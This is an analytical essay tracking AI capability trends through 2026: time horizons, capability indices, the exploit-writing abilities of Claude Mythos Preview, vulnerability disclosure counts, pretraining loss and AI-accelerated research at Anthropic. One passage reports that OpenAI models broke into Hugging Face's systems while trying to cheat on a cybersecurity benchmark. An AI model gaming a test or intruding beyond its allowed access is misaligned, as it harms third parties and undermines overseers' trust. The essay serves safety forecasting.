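METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI ran a similar test with its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested, including the two at the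 top of the ECI, met the standard for an employee.

The gap between extrapolated time horizons and those seen in actual use may be growing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. A constant gap would not change the trend, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did.

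These results give good reason to doubt that an AI with a one-week horizon could replace an employee for a week. They are less reassuring about safety, because some dangerous work is easy to check. For example, it is clear whether a program has broken into a computer, so an attacker's task can resemble METR's clean, well-specified tasks more closely than an office worker's does. The pooled measures probably overstate r for harms that depend on judgement over many months.

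### How long the change went unnoticed

METR raised the possibility of a faster trend in its original report of March 2025, about six months after the first reasoning models, but only six data points supported it. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated doubling times of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and concluded that progress was probably a little faster than before.

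Around the end of 2025, Epoch AI reported that the ECI's pace had nearly doubled, and dated the break to April 2024, about 20 months earlier. The report came over a year after the first reasoning models. In April 2026, Epoch AI followed with a comparison of eight curves, the first careful test on later data.

Despite the earlier reports, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, was still unsure in January 2026 whether the trend had sped up. Cotra therefore predicted that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, only slightly above what the old trend implied, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the prediction much too conservative. By November, GPT-6 Astra had reached a time horizon of a working week, at the top of the forecast range.

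Some of the delay was unavoidable, because a single high score cannot show whether the pace has changed. An analyst who accepted the nine-month step and expected the old rate to continue from the higher level would have predicted an ECI score of 141 by 16 April 2025. OpenAI released o3 that day, and it scored 147, too far above the prediction to dismiss as noise. On current scores, the steeper slope was visible after about seven months, though an analyst could still have taken o3 for a second step. Nobody could have done this calculation at the time, because Epoch AI had not yet published the index.

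A developer that kept using the old trend line until Epoch AI's study in April 2026 would have underestimated the best models by about 17 points, or more than two and a half years of progress at the old rate. If it had tested each new model, it would have seen the higher level but still expected too little progress before the next test.

Another change may already be under way. The best ECI score rose 13 points a year in the 13 months from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and 22 points a year in the 13 months from then to Fable 5.2. These endpoints exaggerate the contrast, because GPT-5 Pro was below the trend line and Fable 5.2 was above it. But METR found a similar change in Anthropic's internal index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The public learned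 of the speedup in Anthropic's index in November 2026, about 13 months after it began.

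## Finding software flaws: Claude Mythos Preview and after, 2026

The ECI and METR's time horizon track general ability, but safety rules usually cover specific dangers. One of these, skill at breaking into computers, appeared to increase suddenly in spring 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it chose not to release publicly because the model was so good at attacking software.

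A cyberattacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something forbidden, such as taking over the machine. The evidence for a jump is much stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws.

### A model for selected partners

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with a limited group of companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing, backed by up to $100 million in usage credits. The partners, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, were to find and repair flaws before similar models became widely available. Anthropic said it had already used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

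Anthropic stated in the model's system card, a safety report published with it, that its safety policy had not required the restriction. Staff had been using an early version since 24 February, so the jump in capability came at least six weeks before the announcement.

The company's first results are in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) added two benchmarks led by university researchers, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

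| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 | 181 |
| Complete takeovers in about 7,000 runs on open-source software | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench: flaws fully exploited, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym: flaws exploited as intended, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |

Anthropic ran both models on all four tests, though the ExploitBench team checked the results on its own test. Opus 4.6's two Firefox successes came from several hundred attempts.

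These tests measure complete success, which makes the gains look especially abrupt. In the runs on open-source software, Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds, a little over twice as many as Opus 4.6. The difference was far greater at the most severe end of the scale. On ExploitGym, the success rate rose from 1.7% to 17.5%, or 2.5 units in log-odds, which is slightly more than o1 gained over GPT-4o on ARC-AGI-1. If an exploit needed five independent stages, the chance of completing each stage would only have to rise from 44% to 71% to produce this tenfold gain. That would still be a large improvement in two months.

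Anthropic says it did not train the model specifically for these dangerous skills, and that they were a by-product of general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

### Finding flaws was already easier

One of the flaws Mythos Preview found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic found it and several dozen others in a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total. Human experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating on 89% of them.

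Earlier models might also have found the flaws that Anthropic showcased for Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites the security company AISLE, which reported that even some small, openly available models could recognise several of them. This is only partial evidence against a jump, because recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

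Curl, a widely used and heavily checked networking program, was a harder test. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools, though other users praised its low rate of false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and identified more accurately which flaws mattered. The model's skill at writing exploits helps with both, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real.

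### Above the trend in independent tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It completed only 38% more steps on average than the next best model, Opus 4.6 (22 compared with 16), but it finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which Opus 4.6 never did.

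The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company. But performance was still rising when each run reached AISI's limit on computation, so the test may have understated the model's ability.

After OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, some readers concluded that Mythos Preview was nothing special. pointestimate's *How good is Mythos?* counted three completed network attacks for Mythos Preview and two for GPT-5.5, with very wide uncertainty. But AISI's first results came from an early version of Mythos Preview. In a later report, the newer version completed the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second simulation, which no other model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to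 separate six successes from three with confidence, but the second simulation also favours Mythos Preview.

AISI tracks progress by estimating a time horizon for cyber tasks at 80% reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of how quickly this horizon was doubling before Mythos Preview. The November 2025 estimate was every eight months, which AISI revised in February 2026 to every 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Leaving out any single model changed the newer estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it did not depend on one unusual result.

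Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the two trends. AISI could not determine how far above, because on every attempt Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks that take a person eight hours or more, even under a tight limit on computation. The longest of these tasks takes a person 12 hours.

Epoch AI avoided this ceiling by pooling about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into an index built like the ECI. The index mostly measures skill at exploiting flaws. It puts the April version of Mythos Preview 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from four tests or groups of tests, and Anthropic supplied the model's results on three of them. The fourth is AISI's simulations, so Anthropic's own testing is unlikely to account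 for the whole lead.

Mythos Preview was above the existing cyber trends. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts it and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps AISI had observed. The same study found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind. If that lag held, an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and defenders would have until then to prepare. However, AISI warned that the lag might not hold after such a large jump.

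### The surge in disclosed flaws

Software companies list known flaws in a public catalogue, where each gets a CVE number and usually a severity rating. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* reported that 21 notable organisations had disclosed about 1,500 flaws of high or critical severity in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview.

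Epoch AI later revised the June figure to about 1,550 and the earlier record from roughly 440 to 490, which reduced the ratio to just over three. July's total was about 2,500, five times the earlier record. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) also covers every organisation that reports to the catalogue, and the rise across that whole group continued into the autumn.

| Month | High- and critical-severity flaws published |
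| --- | --- |
| Monthly average, 2025 | About 1,630 |
| March 2026 | 2,926 |
| April 2026 | 2,561 |
| June 2026 | 4,125 |
| August 2026 | 7,045 |
| October 2026 | 8,492 |
| November 2026 | 7,995 |

These numbers are a poor measure of when models improved. Flaws can be published months after they are found. Anthropic's disclosure rules allow up to 135 days before it publishes details, so a flaw it found in April might not appear until late August. Project Glasswing also paid for far more searching, and OpenAI started a similar programme in May, so the number of finds could rise sharply with no change in the models. Changes in reporting can also raise the count, as when Linux began issuing its own CVE numbers in February 2024 and then added thousands of entries for old fixes.

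The counts can also be too low. Anthropic said in May that Mythos Preview had helped find more than 10,000 serious flaws, many of them still unpublished. Still, the surge shows that people could find and confirm serious flaws in large numbers once they had capable models and the money to run them.

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), published in August, looked at individual projects as well as totals. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed six flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August, and METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of them. Microsoft disclosed 1,927 by 11 August, up from 1,243 in all of 2025, but credited AI for only 26. Flaws credited to AI also account for a small share of the rise across the large catalogues. The rest may come from people using AI without saying so or from people looking harder, and the records don't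 distinguish between the two. Disclosures of more severe flaws generally grew more slowly.

### Mathematics, algorithms and real attacks

METR also examined whether discovery had sped up in other fields. It found that discovery in mathematics probably had, though the change was hard to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July 2026, but not every paper reports a discovery. AI had also helped solve three problems from five established lists of open problems in 2026, including half of a two-part problem. One result was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra.

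Improvements to algorithms showed no clear acceleration. METR followed seven long-running records, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish, the speed of commercial optimisation software and the time needed to train a small language model. AI contributed to two of the seven, but neither showed a change of slope like the one in security. METR suggests that the fields may differ because people spent more on AI searches for flaws, because the work may suit language models better, or because AI companies may be keeping improved algorithms secret. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that errors probably remain.

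Attacks have grown much more slowly than disclosures. The security company VulnCheck, which METR quotes, counted 10% more exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while disclosures rose by 45%. The share of flaws exploited therefore fell by about a quarter. Attackers often take months or years to use a published flaw, so the effect of the 2026 surge in disclosures may not be visible yet.

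In late July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. According to Epoch AI, they combined at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems. The incident showed that models could attack real systems, which AISI's simulations on test networks had not established.

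### What could explain the jump

*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in the spring by Benjamin Todd, gives several explanations for Mythos Preview's results on general and coding tests. These explanations imply different results for the models that followed.

The result may have been chance, or Anthropic may have been catching up after trailing on the general index. In either case, later models should fall back to the old trend, and other companies' models should show no jump. GPT-5.5's three-month lead on the cyber index, 16 days later, makes chance less likely. Catching up is a weak explanation for the cyber results because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had already been the best model on AISI's network attack test.

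Todd also considered an unusually large training run as an explanation for the jump. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large, though a company can charge more for other reasons. If size was the cause, the jump should be a one-time shift in level, so the next model of that size should improve only modestly and smaller models should take time to catch up.

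Early results fit this prediction. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, released seven weeks after the Mythos announcement, succeeded in 16.6%. Mythos 5, the direct successor released in June, succeeded in 36.7%, a gain of only 0.3 log-odds units over Mythos Preview in two months.

A third possibility is that models were acquiring general skills for long tasks, such as planning and correcting their own errors. Todd thought these skills could keep progress on such tasks accelerating. This explanation fits Anthropic's account of a by-product and the gains on AISI's long simulations. It fits less well with Mythos 5's modest improvement and with METR's November estimate that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, no faster than it had measured in January.

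Todd proposed testing whether Mythos Preview's general coding skills had improved as much as Anthropic's internal index suggested. If they had, its time horizon should be about 40 hours at 50% reliability and six hours at 80%. METR's measurement did not settle the question because it used an early version of the model, as abstatisticalconsulting points out in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*. In any case, METR's tasks could not then reliably measure a time horizon of 40 hours.

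Todd doubted a fourth explanation, that AI had greatly sped up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, but Todd preferred an outside estimate of 1.6 times. That gain would speed up overall progress by only about a fifth, because research also needs computation. Anthropic also attributed the model's gains to other causes.

The general index, the ECI, shows no sign that a faster trend began in April. Scores for GPT-5.5 Pro in April and Claude Fable 5 in June were within two points of the existing trend line, and the leading July releases, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were about two points below it. The trend may have steepened in the autumn. The evidence from spring and summer best fits a level shift produced by a large training run, with the gain concentrated in long computer tasks.

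### One ability or all of them?

Epoch AI had not published an official ECI score for Mythos Preview when Todd wrote. Outside analysts estimated about 161, though Todd was told this might be slightly too high. The trend line from September 2026 gives 159.5 for 7 April, so by that estimate the model was about 1.5 points, or a little over a month, ahead of the trend.

| Measure | Mythos Preview's lead over trend |
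| --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | 7 months (90% interval 3 to 13) |
| AISI's cyber time horizon | Well above trend, but too high to measure |
| Anthropic's internal general index | About 4 months |
| ECI, from outside estimates | About 1 month |

On the central estimates, skill at writing exploits jumped while the ECI moved little. The difference could be smaller, because the 90% band around the ECI trend extends about five months on each side and the cyber lead could be as short as three months. The gain also seems to have gone beyond security, since the model made six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's internal index. Todd's best guess is that this index gives more weight to coding and independent work, while the ECI depends more on difficult mathematics.

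A developer that used the ECI to estimate J, the largest jump its safety margin must absorb, would have allowed for about one month of unexpected progress. For cyberattacks, it would have needed to allow for seven months, or thirteen to cover the top of the interval. Tracking cyber skill separately would have helped only if the tests were hard enough, and AISI's longest tasks were already too easy when the jump happened.

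## Faster pretraining and faster progress inside laboratories, autumn 2026

Benchmarks measure finished models, usually after release. In November 2026, two publications gave outsiders information about earlier stages of development. OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text before any reinforcement learning, and METR reported on eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. Both found that progress had sped up, at OpenAI since about February 2026 and at Anthropic since about October 2025. The cause is disputed, and it affects whether the faster pace will last.

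### Thirteen models and one set of code

A language model's training starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and the result is called a base model. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the usual score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 90% gives 0.11. The pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average loss over every token in a test set. An average of 0.7 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 50%.

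On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published this number for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI had measured all of them on the same held-out sample of its own code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that better prediction accounts for most of what looks like many separate advances in AI. Publishing the data would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

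Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The steeper line drops by about 0.12 between February and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, which is more than the shallower line drops between GPT-3.5 and February. By AI Impacts' formula, the fall since February came about four and a half years ahead of the earlier trend.

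The ratio of 7.1 is less certain than it looks, because the old rate it is measured against is very small. If the old rate had been 0.04 a year instead of 0.022, the new one would be only four times as fast. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

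A straight line also fits the years before the break poorly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although they were almost three years apart. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025 that did about as well as GPT-5.5 did in April 2026. OpenAI therefore had a base model of GPT-5.5's quality fourteen months earlier, but then released models built on weaker ones. The lasting improvement began with GPT-5.3 and was still continuing in November, when an internal model was ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. METR left that internal model out of its fit.

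### Why scaling laws predict a slowdown

Researchers usually describe pretraining with a scaling law of this form:

L = L_min + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the effective compute used in pretraining, and A and α are constants fitted to past training runs. L_min is a floor that no model can get below, because there are often several sensible things a programmer could have written next.

In an invented example, the loss starts 0.40 above the floor, α is 0.05 and C quadruples every year. The gap then shrinks by about 7% a year, so loss falls by 0.027 in the first year, 0.025 in the second and 0.023 in the third. Because steady growth in computation reduces loss by slightly less each year, anyone applying the law in 2025 would have expected OpenAI's curve to flatten.

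For loss to fall seven times as fast from the same starting value, the logarithm of C has to grow seven times as fast. Whether a company could manage that depends heavily on how fast C was growing before.

| Growth in C before the break | Growth in C needed over the next nine months |
| --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold a year | About 8-fold |
| 2-fold a year | About 38-fold |
| 4-fold a year | About 1,400-fold |

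No company could reach the last row by buying more chips, but a company could reach the first row by fixing its training methods and then building a bigger model. The flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 suggests that OpenAI was nearer the first row, because under the scaling law a flat loss means that C hardly grew. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall in loss came from bigger training runs.

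### Could the measurement be at fault?

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve was an artefact. Mowshowitz, who reports this, doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. The sample's size matters less when comparing models, because all 13 predicted the same code. An unusually hard sample would raise every score, so its effect would mostly cancel out.

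A more specific complaint concerns the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 3% fewer tokens, a model that understands the code equally well spreads the same total loss over fewer tokens, and its average loss per token rises from, say, 0.90 to 0.93. That would hide more than a year of progress at the old rate. Tokenizers do have this effect between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token.

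But GPT-4o came out in 2024, so its tokenizer cannot have produced a break in February 2026. At most, it made the earlier slope look too shallow and METR's ratio too large.

OpenAI's own code is also a narrow subject. Raschka mentions that companies adjust the share of code in the training data, among other things, and a larger share could improve predictions of code without making the model much better at anything else. Models that anyone can download provide some evidence against this worry. Ivanov compared their loss with their ECI scores in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, and got similar results with code, web text and a mixture of other data.

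Anthropic's figures are better evidence that something changed, because a quirk in OpenAI's sample could not have affected them. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's caution that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. METR reads the curve as showing that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the break is less clear than OpenAI's.

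### Two years of research at once

A few days after METR's analysis, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objected that it had left out the most ordinary explanation. OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. In gw's account, OpenAI solved its training problems, applied what it had learned in the meantime, and then used computing power it had been unable to use before. gw counts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so there was time for a few overlapping increases in scale.

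gw does not claim that this is certainly what happened, only that other explanations have to beat it.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together that is about 44-fold in six years, or 3.5-fold every two years. OpenAI needed about eight times as much effective compute in the first row of the table above. If two years of saved-up research supplied a factor of 3.5, larger training runs would have to supply a factor of a little over two, which is quite modest.

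That estimate is rough, because Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, roughly two million times less than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and they suspect that data quality matters less for large models. Some methods also help mainly at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers in which one design saves 10% of the computation in a small run but makes a large run four times as efficient. A company that cannot get large runs to work would miss the larger benefit until it can, and then get all of it at once. Patel and Han likewise think the main value of better designs was to make very large runs possible, for instance by keeping training stable.

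The backlog may also help explain why OpenAI's break was sharper than Anthropic's. METR suggests that part of the difference may come from the years before 2026, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling, so Anthropic had less to catch up on.

### AI help with pretraining

The more worrying possibility is that AI models were already speeding up the research. If so, better models would lead to better training methods, which would lead to better models, and progress could keep accelerating.

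The timing makes this a weak explanation for the break. A new training method must go into a large run before it can affect a released model's loss, which the commentator dprkay guesses takes three to six months. By that guess, the help behind a February 2026 break would have had to come between roughly August and November 2025, from much weaker models. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also expects the main effect to come later. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms is possible as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

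AI help is a better candidate for the continued fall in the summer and autumn. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data are the sort an automated researcher could find by trial and error, training on one mixture, testing the result, and then trying another. Data accounted for most of the gains in Patel and Han's experiments, so automating that work could matter a lot.

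The two explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its loss should soon fall more slowly. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.04 to 0.05 a year, which is about twice the rate before the break and less than a third of the rate after it. If AI is doing more and more of the research, loss should keep falling at 0.156 a year or faster, despite the scaling law.

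Davidmanheim quotes Pachocki's forecast that "further transformative capabilities" will appear as log-perplexity enters a window from about 0.70 to 0.68. A company would cross that window in seven weeks at the post-break rate, compared with eleven months at the rate before 2026.

### What loss misses

GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica reports that they scored 127 and 149 on the ECI. (Epoch AI's September scores list o3 at 147.) The 22-point gain came in less than a year, when it would have taken more than three years at the pace of models without reasoning training. Monitoring OpenAI's pretraining loss alone would not have revealed the arrival of reasoning models.

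In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. At Anthropic too, large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability but barely changed the loss. Kaplan concludes from this that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, and so sees drawbacks in Pachocki's proposal to base limits on it.

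Ivanov estimated that about half of the progress in the best open models came from something other than better prediction. Among open reasoning models whose base models had equal loss, ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores did, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is not sure that the figure applies to the leading closed models.

If it did apply, OpenAI's data would be very puzzling. If half of progress comes through loss, and loss starts to fall seven times as fast, overall progress should be about four times as fast. No such speedup happened in 2026. METR found no break at the corresponding time in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index (MCI), from the November study by Kinniment and colleagues.

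On 5 December, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested a reason. Models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how well they use a long answer, and gains in the second skill can raise benchmark scores without changing loss. The balance between the two skills has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. Both indices let a model write as much as it needs, so they measure both skills, while loss measures only the first. METR published this as a research note, which gets less review than its reports, and Techkoll describes it as a hypothesis.

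The METR researchers' explanation fits the history of GPT-4o and o3 well. To account for steady overall progress in 2026, it also requires that gains in the use of long answers slowed just as prediction improved. That could be a coincidence, or it could have a simple cause, such as OpenAI moving researchers and computing power back to pretraining once large runs worked again. One could test the explanation by giving the same models problems without room to write out their reasoning. If it is right, scores should show a break in early 2026.

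Capability gains may have sped up even though the indices could not show it yet. The two leading models of November were at the top of the range consistent with Epoch AI's trend, and many benchmarks have little room left for higher scores.

A developer setting a safety margin can't reliably use loss in place of the ECI, or the ECI in place of loss. In 2024 the ECI rose faster than before while OpenAI's loss barely moved, and in 2026 the reverse happened. Even with a perfect forecast of loss, the developer would not know which abilities a model would have at that loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

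### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's other November study covered a different company, Anthropic, and a different measure. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

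The central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR compared the growth of AECI scores from March 2024 to October 2025 with their growth since then.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
| --- | --- |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
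| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The third row is an important qualification. METR gives two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.9 is the better guide.

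AP (2026) reported the finding as showing that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower and covers only improvement on well-specified tasks. METR and Epoch AI had both found models much stronger on such tasks than on work that calls for judgement.

The public cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it was and was not free to discuss. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible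 interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

Outsiders had already lost information this way in August, when Anthropic's public report described a significant speedup from AI that fell short of a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. One of its main indicators implied 1.97. "Less than two" was accurate, but readers would have learned more from "roughly two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this risk, though it agreed that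 catastrophic risks from those models were low.

### How much of the speedup came from AI?

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace has doubled, AI would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, and other causes would account for the rest. METR is confident that the company was not simply increasing its training computation faster than before. It also thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025.

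Whether 80% is believable depends on how much AI helps each researcher. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone more than doubled what individual researchers got done.

Doubling researchers' output does not double the pace of progress, though. Todd estimates that a 1.6-fold gain in productivity makes progress about a fifth faster. If the same relationship holds for larger gains, doubling productivity speeds up progress by only about 30%. Reaching 1.8 times the old pace would require about a 4.5-fold gain, more than the fourfold gain Todd doubted. So for METR's 80% to be right, either productivity must have risen very sharply or AI must also be saving computing power, for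 example by choosing better experiments. METR may have seen evidence of one or the other, but nobody outside the two organisations can tell.

Some of the people METR interviewed gave other explanations. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a factor other than AI, but its name is redacted in the published report.

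### One doubling for each company

The strongest published challenge to METR's view is a comment on its report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread. The industry's best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024. nostalgebraist separated the scores by company and found that the speedup was OpenAI's, which was ahead of everyone else for a while afterwards. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, which is visible in the public ECI without internal data.

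On this reading, each company's rate of progress about doubled once, when it scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning, and OpenAI did this first. If AI assistance had then doubled the rate again, the best scores in the industry should now be rising four times as fast as before 2024, but they are not. nostalgebraist also points out that nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speedup, because agents were not good enough then, so it is odd to need them to explain a later speedup that looks the same.

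METR's figures fit this fairly well. Its baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, includes OpenAI's fast period, so adding other companies' models should shrink the measured acceleration, and it does, from 1.9 to 1.4. METR's statement about training computation is also consistent with the idea, because a company can move a growing share of its computation into reinforcement learning without the total growing any faster.

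The argument cannot explain the loss data. Reinforcement learning has almost no effect on pretraining loss, yet this loss fell faster in 2026 at OpenAI and, less clearly, at Anthropic, so at least one other thing must have changed. Epoch AI had the same difficulty explaining the 2024 break, when several changes happened at once.

### A step with a gentler slope after it

dprkay proposed a different reading of the same chart. METR fitted a single change in slope, but Mythos Preview was far better than the Anthropic models around it, which suggests a step. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the chart with one. METR had argued against a step alone. A step at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matched the points quite well, and starting the new slope ten weeks later changed the figure only to 1.69.

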